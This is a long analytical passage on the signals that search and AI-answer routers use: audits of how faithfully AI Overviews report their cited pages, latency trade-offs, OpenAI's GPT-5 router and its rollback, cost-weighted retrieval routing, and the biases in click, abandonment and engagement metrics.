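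Xu and colleagues used a language model to split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each one with the full text of the cited pages. They counted 11.0% as unsupported. The cited pages didn't mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with each other on 1.4%. One Overview stated that Artemis II orbits the Moon, but according to the page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. The cited pages supported every claim in only 42% of the Overviews.

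The checker seems fairly reliable. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 98 of 100 sampled cases, and both errors favored Google. Missing and changed pages are a bigger problem. The researchers didn't collect text from social media and video sites, which many Overviews cite. If those sites supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed between the Overview and the check, so correct claims about them often looked wrong. The true unsupported share on these queries is therefore probably somewhat below 11%.

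These figures measure faithfulness to the cited pages, so a false claim can pass, as when an Overview accurately repeats a load volume that a dealer made up. A true statement would fail if none of the cited pages contained it.

### Why good sources don't guarantee a faithful answer

Xu and colleagues also scored the credibility of the cited websites from 0 to 1. Overview sources averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the results on the same page. Aral and colleagues had found the opposite, and Xu and colleagues suggest that a coarser rating scale may explain the difference. But in Xu and colleagues' appendix, Overview sources still scored higher on a coarser rating from the same organisation that Aral and colleagues had relied on, so the choice of queries or changes at Google are more likely causes.

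Much of the gap probably comes from social media and other unvetted user content, which made up 14% of the Overviews' sources and 41% of the ordinary results. Two of the alternative rating sets cover a narrower range of sites, and among pages covered by either one, the original credibility gap shrank to less than 0.01.

The abstract describes source quality and faithfulness as "largely independent", which is plausible, but the paper offers little evidence for it. It doesn't report how strongly the two are correlated, and its results by topic suggest some connection. The five topics with the best-supported claims were health, politics, science, business and hobbies, and all five were among the six with the most credible sources. These averages don't show whether the two are related within individual Overviews, because topics differ in other ways too.

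A router that relies on source quality may prevent only some of the errors in an answer. Suppose 90% of what the sources state is true, and the system reports them faithfully in 89% of its claims. If the two are independent, about 80% of the claims faithfully report something true. If stricter source selection raised the accuracy of the sources to 98%, that share would rise to 87%. Even perfect sources would raise it only to 89%, because the remaining errors arise when the model writes the answer. To catch those errors, the system has to compare the finished answer with its sources, then correct it or show links instead.

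### What publishers can influence

Match scores have practical advantages over many other signals. They require almost no additional computation, because the search engine already calculates them to rank passages. They are available in time to change the response, and they can reliably show when a search returned the wrong subject. Users can't distort them with an accidental click or a thumbs-up for a pleasant tone, unless the operator trained the ranking on such behaviour.

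Publishers have more influence. The car dealer who fills his pages with likely questions to raise his match scores can also exploit a sufficiency check. If the shopper asks which van will be cheaper to run, he can name one on his page, which counts as a plausible answer, while an honest page explaining that it depends on her mileage may count as inconclusive. If he repeats the claim on three websites, the retrieved passages will also agree with each other.

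## Latency budgets and the cost of waiting

Delay is one of the most reliable measurements a router has. The operator can time every response to the millisecond, and a car dealer who can raise his pages' match scores has little influence over how long the system takes to respond. But delay doesn't measure what the user gains by waiting.

### From limit to goal

A latency budget starts out as a constraint. If v(a) is the value of the outcome from route a, t(a) is the delay and B is the budget, the router's task is to:

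maximise E[v(a)] subject to t(a) ≤ B

Under this rule, a one-second answer is no better than a two-second answer if both fit the budget. A limit on average delay is more flexible, because the system can use the time it saves on easy requests for harder ones. If the router drafts a closed-book answer to measure the model's confidence, that draft also uses part of the budget.

A latency budget becomes a proxy when the operator treats speed as a sign of good service. In *The Google Gospel of Speed*, Hoelzle describes how Google came close to this when he ran its infrastructure. The company had a "fixed latency budget", and engineers whose new feature slowed search had to drop it, fix it or save at least as much time elsewhere. This rule makes sense for a results page that many teams work on, since each could otherwise add a small delay that seemed harmless. But it makes no exception for a slow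 feature that greatly improves the results.

Hoelzle supports the rule by adding up everyone's waiting time. If each of 245 million American internet users waits five seconds, they lose nearly 39 years in total. At $30 an hour, that is about $10 million, or four cents each. Adding up the benefit of a better page would multiply it by the same number of users, so the total doesn't show whether the wait is worthwhile.

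### Slowing search down on purpose

The best-known evidence that small delays matter comes from experiments in which search companies deliberately slowed their own results. *Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (Brutlag, 2009) compared users whose results Google delayed with a control group.

| Added delay | Point in the page load | Duration | Change in daily searches per user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
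| 50 ms | Before the page header | 4 weeks | None reported |
| 100 ms | Before the page header | 4 weeks | −0.20% |
| 200 ms | After the header | 6 weeks | −0.29% |
| 200 ms | After the adverts | 4 weeks | −0.30% |
| 400 ms | After the header | 6 weeks | −0.59% |

The effect grew with exposure. People given the 400-millisecond delay searched 0.44% less than the control group in the first three weeks and 0.74% less in the next three. Over the five weeks after Google removed the delay, they still searched 0.21% less.

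These effects are small for any one person. At the 0.59% rate, someone who searches ten times a day would make about one fewer search every 17 days. The experiment didn't measure whether the missing search was for a cinema time or a medical symptom, or whether anyone made a worse decision without it.

Brutlag assumes that, other things being equal, more searches reflect more satisfied users. That is reasonable here because Google changed only the delay. It is much less reasonable when a router chooses between a quick answer and a slow one, since a slow but complete answer may save the user follow-up searches.

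Microsoft's Eric Schurman presented similar experiments on Bing at the same 2009 conference. *The Cost of Latency*, in Perspectives, reports that a two-second slowdown reduced queries per user by 1.8% and revenue per user by 4.3%. *Impact of Response Latency on User Behaviour in Mobile Web Search* (Arapakis, Park and Pielot, 2021) adds that satisfaction fell by 3.8%, but gives the delay as 1.5 seconds. According to DBTA's *Experiments in Web Search Performance*, a one-second delay on Bing made users take almost two seconds longer to respond, perhaps because their attention wandered.

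The measured harm from delay depends heavily on the metric. In the Bing figures, revenue per query fell by about 2.5%, so an operator who judged routes by revenue would penalise delay more than twice as heavily as one who counted queries. Souders (2010) reports in *WPO* that a 400-millisecond delay at Yahoo reduced full-page traffic by 5–9%, roughly ten times the drop in searches that Google found for the same delay.

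Marissa Mayer, then at Google, described a test in which traffic and revenue fell by 20%, probably mostly because of page length or some other difference besides delay. Users had asked for 30 results per page instead of 10, and the longer page took 0.9 seconds instead of 0.4. A popular account that Perspectives quotes attributes the whole drop to the extra half-second. But Brutlag's experiment, which changed only the delay, found an effect about one thirtieth as large for 400 milliseconds.

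### How much delay people notice

Laboratory studies suggest that people tolerate longer delays than the traffic data might imply. In Brutlag, Hutchinson and Stone's *User Preference and Search Engine Latency*, 40 adults each made 140 searches on two mock engines, one yellow and one blue. One engine returned results in a quarter of a second, and the other took two, three, four or five seconds, depending on the participant. The researchers didn't tell participants about the difference in speed.

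Participants said which engine they preferred, if either, after each of the 12 blocks in which they had to use both. They had no preference in 58% of these ratings overall, and in 69 of 96 ratings even when the slow engine took five seconds. The queries they had seen affected the ratings at least as much as the delay did. But when participants could choose an engine for the last ten searches, those whose slow engine took four or five seconds chose the fast one more often. Delay seems to have influenced which engine they chose while barely affecting the preferences they stated, although each of those groups had only eight people.

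Arapakis and colleagues tested longer delays on mobile phones. They told 30 people that they were evaluating five little-known search sites, then gave them up to five minutes for each task, such as planning how to build a soapbox car. An app hid every page behind the word "loading" for a fixed time, between 0.3 and 13 seconds. Ratings differed significantly with the delay on five of eight scales, such as frustrating to satisfying, but dropped clearly only at the longest delay, which was 8.7 seconds for half of the participants and 13 seconds for the rest.

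The researchers put the limit of tolerance at 7–10 seconds, about four times the figure from desktop studies. With only 30 participants, the lack of a significant drop in ratings at shorter delays is weak evidence that those delays did no harm. In their statistical model, ratings decline gradually from the start, and the risk of the worst rating grows faster as delays lengthen. The time limit was fixed, so longer delays also left people less time to read. This could have made their plans for the soapbox car worse even where ratings didn't fall, but nobody graded the plans.

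Waiting can even make a service seem better. The business-school researchers Ryan Buell and Michael Norton reported in 2011 that people using a simulated travel site sometimes preferred waiting longer to getting identical results instantly, if the site showed the work it was doing. They called this the labour illusion. It weakens the case for treating speed as good service, but it also means an operator can't take a preference for slow answers as proof that the answers are better.

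In 2013, Jaime Teevan of Microsoft Research and her colleagues proposed "slow search", in which an engine takes much longer than usual when the extra time lets it return better material. Whether the user benefits depends on how much better the material is and how much the decision matters to her.

### What a wait has to earn

A slower route is worthwhile for the user if its expected benefit exceeds the value of her time:

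Δp · S > w · t

Δp is the increase in the chance of a good decision, S is the stake (how much more a good decision is worth than a bad one), w is the value of the user's time and t is the extra wait. The break-even stake is w · t / Δp. If a search raises the chance of a good decision by five percentage points and the user's time is worth $30 an hour, a 20-second wait costs about 17 cents and the search breaks even at a stake of about $3.33. A three-minute wait costs $1.50, which raises the break-even stake to $30.

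The car experiment allows a rough estimate. If one request in 20 resembled the 4Runner pair, users would spend 78 extra minutes on links for each mistake the links prevented, so a mistake would have to cost about $39 for links to break even.

Suppose a system can answer instantly, search for 20 seconds and add five percentage points, or search for three minutes and add ten. The table shows each search's expected net benefit over the instant answer.

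| Stake | 20-second search | 3-minute search | Best route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | −$0.12 | −$1.40 | Instant answer |
| $10 | +$0.33 | −$0.50 | 20-second search |
| $600 | +$29.83 | +$58.50 | 3-minute search |

A 20-second limit rules out the best route for the $600 decision, which costs that user $28.67. If the system also uses the full 20 seconds on every request, it wastes the time of the user with $1 at stake, though she loses only 12 cents.

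These unequal losses matter when the stakes vary widely. Suppose one request in 100 has $600 at stake and the others have $1 each. Searching for 20 seconds every time gains an average of 18 cents per request, while searching for three minutes every time loses 80 cents. A router that matched the wait to the stake would gain about 59 cents, more than three times as much as the better fixed policy.

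The value of a second also changes during a wait. Coding Horror's *Speed Still Matters* quotes usability expert Jakob Nielsen's rule of thumb that people can keep their attention on an exchange for about ten seconds. After that, they want to do something else. A user who answers her email during a three-minute search loses less than $1.50, but one who watches the screen may find the third minute worse than the first. If the Bing result held for longer waits, lost focus would double the cost of a 20-second search and raise its break-even stake to $6.67.

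Neither the budget nor the measured delay supplies the stake or the gain, so the router has to estimate both from other signals.

### OpenAI's router

OpenAI exposed hundreds of millions of people to this trade-off when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. *Introducing GPT-5* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder problems, and a router that chose between them. The choice was based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and the user's explicit intent, such as an instruction to "think hard about this". Explicit intent is one of the few direct clues users give about how much is at stake.

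OpenAI said it continuously trained the router on three signals: when users switched models, how often they preferred particular responses, and measured correctness. All three have gaps. Users can switch only to a model they know about, and those who leave the slow model may be impatient or may have found that it didn't improve the answers. Correctness is the closest to decision quality, but measuring it requires questions with checkable answers.

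Goldman (2025) reports in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that users complained after the launch about losing control and no longer having their favourite older models. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for paying "pro" users, raised usage limits and said it had fixed faults in the routing. It also let users choose manually between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

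The router got more people to use reasoning models. Soon after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that reasoning use had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. These figures do not measure how often the slower reasoning models helped.

In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) dates the change to a release note of December 11. These users now got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default and had to select reasoning themselves. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

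The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarises *Wired*'s reporting on the reasons for the rollback. An unnamed source said the router had reduced daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer a complex question. OpenAI said feedback showed that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. It also said the change gave people more control, and that it might restore the router for free users once the technology improved. OpenAI had a financial reason for the change too, since reasoning models cost more to run and free and Go users paid little or nothing.

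We can't tell from the public evidence which of these explanations is right. Even if daily users did fall, that would only suggest that some people disliked the waits. A daily count gives the same weight to someone who stops asking trivial questions as to someone who avoids a bad lease. Feedback has a similar weakness, because a user can feel the delay but usually doesn't see the answer the other model would have given.

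Leaving the choice to users doesn't solve the problem either. Before the router, under 1% of free users' activity involved reasoning, and The Decoder points out that most people don't know that models with different abilities exist. Low manual use is therefore weak evidence that people don't want slower answers.

OpenAI had also added an "Answer now" button, which stops the reasoning and produces an immediate response. The Decoder argues that the button makes sense only for engagement figures, and that anyone who wants a good answer should ignore it. That seems too harsh, because a user whose question is worth only $1 to her is right to press it after a few seconds. She knows the stake better than the router does, but she can't tell how much waiting would have improved the answer.

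### Putting a weight on delay

A router can trade delay against quality instead of imposing a fixed limit. Mishra (2026), in *Cost-Aware Query Routing in RAG*, scores each route b with:

U(b) = w_Q · Q(b) − w_L · L(b) − w_C · C(b)

Q is expected quality, and L and C are expected delay and token cost, both rescaled from 0 to 1. The default weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The system's four routes fetch zero, three, five or ten passages. The system adjusts its quality estimates to each question's length and wording.

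Changing the weight on delay can change the route chosen for the same question. Before any adjustment, Mishra assumes a quality of 0.52 and a delay of 8 milliseconds with no passages, and a quality of 0.74 and a delay of 60 milliseconds with five. The higher quality adds 0.6 × 0.22, or 0.13, to the score for five passages. If the rescaling sets the fastest route to 0 and the slowest to 1, the extra delay subtracts 0.12 at the default weight, leaving five passages slightly ahead before token costs. Raising the delay weight to 0.5 increases that penalty to 0.30, which puts the no-passage route clearly ahead.

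Mishra tested these settings on 28 questions with GPT-3.5. Always retrieving three passages, or always retrieving five, used fewer tokens, took less time and scored higher on quality than the default router.

| Policy | Tokens | Delay (ms) | Quality score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default router | 252 | 2,927 | 0.80 |
| Router with more weight on delay | 256 | 2,165 | 0.81 |
| Never retrieve | 250 | 4,457 | 0.80 |
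| Always three passages | 197 | 2,091 | 0.82 |
| Always five passages | 240 | 1,906 | 0.82 |
| Always ten passages | 343 | 1,932 | 0.81 |

The paper's main results are that the router used 26% fewer tokens than always fetching ten passages and took 34% less time than never retrieving. Those baselines were the policy that used the most tokens and the slowest policy, respectively. Comparing the router with the simple policies in between would have reversed the conclusion.

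The router also treated answering without passages as the fastest route, when it was the slowest by a wide margin. Mishra attributes this to the model writing longer and more variable answers when it had no passages to work from. The router therefore penalised retrieval for a delay that retrieval reduced. An operator could avoid this by replacing the assumed delays with measured ones, which are easy to obtain.

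The quality measure is harder to fix. The paper scores an answer by its word overlap with a reference text, so the score hardly distinguishes "1,300 litres with the seats folded" from "2,500 litres with the seats folded". Several of the 28 questions were about Mishra's own routing system, which GPT-3.5 could not have known about, yet a policy of never retrieving scored only 0.02 below the best policy. Mishra acknowledges that the measure doesn't capture accuracy of meaning or satisfaction, and that 28 questions and 15 sentences of source text are too few to generalise from. When the quality score barely varies between routes, the weights on delay and cost almost entirely determine which route scores best.

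### Good estimates, wrong choice

Even with reliable estimates, a router still has to combine them correctly. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Fallback*, tested this on four small open models built to choose from a fixed list of options. Each model received a quality estimate for a fast route and a slow one, the extra cost of the slow route, and a weight λ on that cost. The instructions told it to defer to the slow route only if:

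q_slow − λc > q_fast

The researchers tested each of 128 short questions with two values of λ, one that made the fast route correct and one that made the slow route correct. No model got both decisions right on any question. Two models, SemIf and JevK5, chose the fast route every time.

One question was how many James Bond novels there are. The fast route had an estimated quality of 0.80 and the slow route 0.95. The slow route also had a penalty of 0.20 with a weight of 0.50, so it was worth 0.95 − (0.50 × 0.20) = 0.85. That made it the better choice, but a model called Kev picked the fast route.

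The wording of the rule also mattered. In a separate test where the slow route offered no improvement, a model called Intern correctly chose the fast route for all 64 questions when the instructions compared the gain with the cost. When the instructions expressed the same rule as a comparison of total values, Intern chose the slow route for 32 of the questions. In a live system, those users would have waited longer without getting a better answer.

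When given the two totals already calculated, Kev and JevK5 were right on every pair, but SemIf still failed on more than half. These models have only about four billion parameters each, and the estimates were invented for the test, so larger models may do much better. But a router does not need a language model for this comparison. Once it has the estimates, ordinary code can do the subtraction correctly every time in far less than a millisecond.

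## Clicks and searches that end without one

A router that trades quality against delay needs to estimate the quality of each route. Search companies have long relied heavily on clicks to estimate quality. Clicks cost almost nothing to collect, search logs contain billions of them, and people click to get something they want rather than to answer a researcher's question.

### What a click is supposed to show

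The argument for clicks assumes that users examine the results, that they click the ones that look useful, and that results that look useful are useful. Suppose a shopper searches for the load space of a van, skips a dealer's page at the top of the list and opens a road test in third place. If the assumptions hold, the road test is probably more useful than the dealer's page, and her click provides this information without anyone having to ask her.

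In 2005, Thorsten Joachims and colleagues at Cornell University tracked students' eye movements as they answered questions with Google, and secretly rearranged some of the results pages. When the researchers swapped the top two results, students still clicked the top one more often. This is position bias, the tendency to click a result because of where it appears. The students looked at the top two results about equally often, so they hadn't overlooked the second one. They seem to have trusted Google to put the best result first.

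When the researchers reversed the first ten results, students looked and clicked further down the page, but the results they clicked were less relevant on average. Whether a user clicks a result therefore also depends on the other results shown, so a mediocre page can attract many clicks if the pages listed around it are worse.

Clicks still carried information about relevance. When a student skipped a result and clicked one below it, human judges preferred the clicked result about four times in five. The shopper's click on the road test is fairly good evidence because she passed over the dealer's page to reach it. A click on the top result would have been much weaker evidence.

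Filip Radlinski, Madhu Kurup and Joachims published a later experiment in 2008 that is closer to a router's problem. They deliberately damaged the rankings of a search engine for scientific papers and checked which measures could detect the damage. Total clicks per search and the share of searches without a click did not reliably identify the worse ranking. Interleaving did, by merging two rankings into one list and counting which ranking's results people clicked.

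Interleaving works because both rankings compete for the same user's clicks on the same page. A router usually compares whole pages of different kinds, and it can't interleave a generated summary with a list of links. It has to rely on measures like total clicks, which did badly even when both pages were lists of links.

### Titles, snippets and decoys

People choose a result from its title and snippet (the short extract below the title) before they see the page. Yisong Yue and colleagues found in 2010 that results with more of the query's words in bold in their titles received more clicks than their relevance and position would explain. A dealer who puts likely questions in his titles can therefore increase his clicks as well as his match scores. A snippet's content can also attract clicks for the wrong reason. People in the health experiment, for example, favoured results that contained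 a "yes".

A good snippet can also lose clicks. If the snippet for the road test gives the load space with the seats folded, the shopper doesn't need to open the page. An engine that counts clicks may then rank the road test below a page whose snippet mentions the figure without giving it.

Neighbouring results can change how useful a page seems, even after someone has opened it. A decoy is an option that makes a similar one look better by being clearly worse. For example, a shopper might rate a thorough van review higher because a thinner review of the same van appears beside it. *Decoy Effect in Search Interaction* (2023), a pilot study, found that people were more likely to click a result that had a decoy, and rated it as more useful, after controlling for rank, type of task and differences between users.

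This finding depends heavily on the adjustment for rank. The longer follow-up paper, *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024), compared average usefulness scores for results with and without decoys in three datasets. In two of them the difference was small enough to be chance (0.36 against 0.32, and 0.87 against 0.78), and in the third it was large (0.60 against 0.24). But results with decoys tended to appear at different ranks from the others, so the unadjusted averages could be too high or too low. An experiment that added decoys to pages at random would test the effect more reliably.

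If the effect is real, asking people whether a page was useful won't correct the error in their clicks, because the decoy raises both clicks and usefulness ratings. Having a language model rate the pages may not help either. Liu and He (2024) found that a more obvious piece of misinformation could lead people to rate other misinformation as more credible, and that language models showed this effect across more conditions and topics.

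### Repairing the click

The usual way to correct for misleading snippets is to count only clicks that lead to a long enough visit. Thirty seconds became the common threshold, following 2005 work by Steve Fox and colleagues at Microsoft on which behaviour predicts satisfaction. If a shopper opens the dealer's page, sees no figure and goes back after five seconds, the click no longer counts in the page's favour.

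A time threshold produces errors in both directions. A shopper who wants to know the load space can leave within ten seconds if the page gives it in the first line, but may spend four minutes on a forum thread because she can't find it. Youngho Kim and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that pages differ in topic, length and difficulty, so the time that indicates a satisfied reader should differ too. Adjusting the threshold for each page reduces these errors, but a visit still counts as satisfied when the shopper carefully reads a false figure.

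Position bias has a separate repair, which starts from a simple model:

P(click) = P(user examines the result at that rank) × P(result looks useful once examined)

An engine can estimate how often users examine each rank by moving the same results between ranks at random and comparing their clicks. Suppose users examine the top result 80% of the time and the fourth 20% of the time. If they click page A 24% of the time it appears first and page B 10% of the time it appears fourth, dividing by the examination rates gives corrected click rates of 30% for A and 50% for B. Page B looks more useful despite its lower raw click rate. The correction gives each click in fourth place four times the weight of a click at the top, so estimates for low-ranked results are noisy.

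This model attributes position bias entirely to which results people examine, although the Cornell students examined the second result and still favoured the first. More elaborate models add a term for trust in the ranking. None of these models measures whether a page that looks useful is accurate or suits the reader.

A router adds another difficulty because the route changes how people examine the page. In the experiment on AI Overviews described below, the first ordinary result received 0.23 clicks per search when researchers hid an overview that would have appeared at the top, and 0.12 when they left it visible. The second result received 0.09 and 0.04. An engineer who corrected for position using examination probabilities from pages without overviews would wrongly conclude that these results had lost about half their appeal.

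### When nobody clicks

A search that ends without a click can still succeed if the results page itself meets the user's need. Jane Li, Scott Huffman and Akihito Tokuda described this as good abandonment in 2009. Their work challenged the practice of counting searches without a click as failures, which assumed that people who find something useful open it. They analysed abandoned searches in three countries and found that a significant share could have been good abandonment, with a higher share on phones than on computers in all three. These were estimates of potential successes, since the log of an abandoned search doesn't show whether the person read or understood the answer.

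Most searches now end without a click. The research firm SparkToro estimates that up to 68% of American Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a visit to a public website, according to UCLA Anderson Review. It would be unreasonable to count all of these searches as failures or all of them as successes.

Suppose three people ask how much a van holds with its seats folded, and all three close the page without clicking. The click log has identical entries for them, even though one read the correct figure in an overview, another found nothing useful and gave up, and the third read the seats-up figure and believes it is the one she asked for.

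Other behaviour can partly separate them. The person who gave up may rephrase her question or try another search engine. But the one who believes the wrong figure, as with the 4Runner, has no reason to search again. She may leave as quickly and contentedly as the one who read the right figure, so the most harmful outcome can look the same as success.

### Hiding AI Overviews at random

The best evidence on how AI Overviews affect clicks is a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a service that supplies paid research participants, and had them keep a browser extension installed for two weeks in January and February 2026. Participants had to use Chrome as their only desktop browser and Google as their main search engine.

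The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed any AI Overview and moved the other results up. It sent every search by the remaining 295 to Google's conversational AI Mode. Over 95% of people in the first two groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change or weren't sure, which means few could have changed their behaviour to suit the researchers.

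Those two groups made 70,132 searches. About 42% of these triggered an overview, counting overviews that the extension then hid. The table gives the results from the April 2026 draft.

| Measure | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks to outside sites per search, where an overview triggered | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no click to an outside site, where an overview triggered | 72% | 54% |
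| Clicks to outside sites per search, where none triggered | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Clicks on adverts per search, where an overview triggered | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Satisfaction with Google Search (1 to 5) | about 4 | about 4 |

The searches that triggered no overview serve as a check, because the extension changed nothing on those pages. Clicks there were nearly the same in both groups, so the large difference elsewhere almost certainly came from the overviews.

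A June revision changed the estimates only slightly. Agarwal (2026) puts the fall in clicks at 39.8% and the rise in searches without a click at 34.5% in the abstract for a seminar on the revision, *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*. PPC Land reports that the revised sample has 68,089 searches, and that affected searches averaged 0.37 clicks when the overview was visible and 0.62 when it was hidden. The shares without a click were 73% and 54%, respectively.

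After the two weeks, the researchers moved the roughly 60% of participants who still had the extension to the opposite group. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality* reports that clicks rose among people who lost their overviews and fell among people who got them back.

The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. Hiding one of these raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. When the overview appeared lower down, hiding it made almost no difference (0.68 against 0.69). This suggests that prominence matters a great deal, but Google chose the positions and may place overviews lower for queries where people want a website anyway.

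Clicks also fell mainly in informational searches. The revision found no clear effect for transactional searches, where people want to buy or do something, but these made up only 12% of searches, and only 6% of them triggered an overview. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about shoppers ready to order a van, and somewhat better evidence about those still checking how much it holds.

### Were the lost clicks worth anything?

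Google has argued that overviews mostly remove "bounce clicks", which people quickly abandon. The June revision tested this claim with the kind of signal that dwell-time thresholds use. About four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results page, and about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds without further interaction. Neither figure differed significantly between the groups, nor did the time people spent on the site.

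These comparisons average the extra clicks people make without an overview with the clicks they make either way, which shrinks any difference between the two kinds. Suppose 18% of the clicks people make either way are bounces, compared with 28% of the extra ones. With 0.37 and 0.25 of these clicks per search, respectively, the overall bounce rate in the group without overviews would be 22%. A ten-point gap between the two kinds of click would appear as a four-point gap between the groups. With thousands of clicks in each group, the experiment would probably have detected that, but it could easily have missed the smaller gap that would result if 20% or 21% of the extra clicks were bounces.

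The result is still a real problem for Google's claim, which the company hasn't backed with published data, but it doesn't show that the extra visits helped anyone. All three measures would count a visit as a good click even if the person spent three minutes finding what the overview would have told her in ten seconds.

### How precise is the null result on satisfaction?

In the end-of-study survey, people in the two main groups gave almost identical ratings for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. The June revision calls the differences "precisely estimated nulls". According to the April draft, 713 people in the two groups stayed active for the full two weeks and over 90% of participants answered the survey, which implies about 640 answers. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between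 the groups would be about ±0.14 points, narrow enough to exclude a large change in average ratings.

Overviews could have saved people a worthwhile amount of time even though the survey rules out a large change in ratings. People in the control group averaged 98 searches over the two weeks, so they saw roughly 41 overviews. If each overview had saved ten seconds, the total would be about seven minutes, worth $3.40 at $30 an hour. Few people would notice that and remember it when rating Google as a whole. In an interview with Seufert, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal accepted that the survey could have missed small gains in convenience.

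He also pointed out that the survey did detect a change in the AI Mode group, whose overall satisfaction was 1.14 points lower than the control group's. Many people in that group removed the extension or found ways around it, and those who left were probably the least satisfied, so the true drop may have been larger. The survey could therefore detect an obvious and unwelcome change to every search, but that is weak evidence that it could detect a subtle change to two searches in five.

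The researchers designed the study mainly to measure clicks. Their registered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), lists clicks among the primary outcomes and the survey among the secondary ones, and bases its sample size calculation only on clicks. They planned for about 1,500 participants.

The finding that people searched equally often is much less precise than the one on satisfaction. Over two weeks, people without overviews made about five fewer searches than the control group's 98, with a standard error of 8.6, so the 95% interval runs from about 22 fewer searches to 12 more. When Google deliberately slowed its results, searches changed by well under 1%, an effect too small for this study to detect.

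### Opposite rewards from the same data

An operator could use click data to justify either hiding or showing overviews. Hiding them adds about 25 clicks to websites per 100 affected searches, so a router rewarded for those clicks would learn to hide overviews. If the operator instead counted a search without a click as a success, the router would learn to show overviews, which adds 19 such searches per 100. Either router would improve on its own measure, but the experiment found no gain in reported experience from either policy.

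The same click data can accompany a net gain or a net loss to users, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each of those 19 people saves a minute by not visiting a website, worth 50 cents each or $9.50 in total. Suppose also that one of them leaves with a wrong figure that a website would have corrected. The overviews produce a net gain of $8.50 if the mistake costs her $1, but a net loss of $40.50 if it costs her $50.

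Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews divert traffic from publishers without improving the user's experience. The loss of traffic is well established for desktop users like these, and it matters to publishers whatever the effect on users. The conclusion about users is weaker, because nobody checked what participants came to believe or decided after their searches. The study also found no sign that overviews made people's experience worse.

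The balance might be different on phones, because an overview fills more of a small screen and good abandonment was already more common there in 2009. Google has also changed the design since the experiment, and some overviews now open at full length. *The AI Overview Just Swallowed the SERP*, a post on a search-marketing firm's blog, calls the 39.8% loss a minimum for the new version. That is plausible because prominence seems to matter a lot, but no published experiment has tested the longer overviews.

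### Cited pages that almost nobody opens

People seldom follow the links in overviews to check the summaries. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults on a panel that the Pew Research Center used and that was designed to be as representative as possible. They visited Google search pages 91,121 times that month. About 18% of their searches produced an overview, and only about 1% of visits to those pages led to a click on a cited source.

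People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one. Ending a session, like not clicking, could mean that the person found an answer or gave up. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the wording of the query and each person's habits, but this was not an experiment, and queries that trigger overviews may be easier to answer on the page. The researchers collected the results pages in April, so some panellists may have seen different pages in March.

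Agarwal and Sen report that about 8% of clicks come from links inside overviews. This looks much higher than Chapekis and colleagues' figure, partly because the two have different denominators. At 0.37 clicks per affected search, 8% of clicks would be about three clicks per 100 affected searches. Chapekis and colleagues also counted only the first three cited links, and only if the panellist went there next.

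Either rate is so low that most readers of an overview will never find out whether the cited pages support it. In the largest audit of overviews, the cited pages did not support about one claim in nine. Source clicks are also too rare to be much use to a router as a sign that people are checking. At one source click per 100 visits, comparing two types of question would take thousands of searches, and the clicks still wouldn't distinguish readers who doubted the summary from those who liked it and wanted more.

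## Time spent, repeat use and retention

A bug in an experiment once made Microsoft's search engine, Bing, show very poor results to some of its users, and two of the company's main measures of success improved. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, so each query brought in roughly 18% more revenue. People had to search again because the first results didn't help, and they clicked more adverts because the adverts looked relevant by comparison.

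Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere. If Bing had judged the experiment by either number, it would have had a reason to make its results worse.

Unlike a click, which reflects a single search, time spent, repeat use and retention are measured over a visit or several weeks. Each can rise for a good reason or a bad one.

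| Measure | What it counts | A good reason for a rise | A bad reason for a rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queries per session | Searches in one visit | The user is exploring | Earlier results failed |
| Reformulations | Rephrased versions of a query | She has learnt what to ask | The results missed the point |
| Watch time | Minutes spent on videos | She enjoys them | She finds it hard to stop |
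| Purchases | Orders or money spent | She found what suits her | A false claim persuaded her |
| Sessions per user | Visits per person in a fixed period | The service helps her | The last visit left the task unfinished |
| Daily users | People who use the service on a given day | More people find it useful | A default setting sends them there |
| Retention | Share of users who return after a set time | The service is worth returning to | They don't know of a better one |

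### Which part of the total should rise

One of Bing's long-term goals was a larger share of all web searches, so its teams had an incentive to increase the number of queries. Kohavi and colleagues split that number into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

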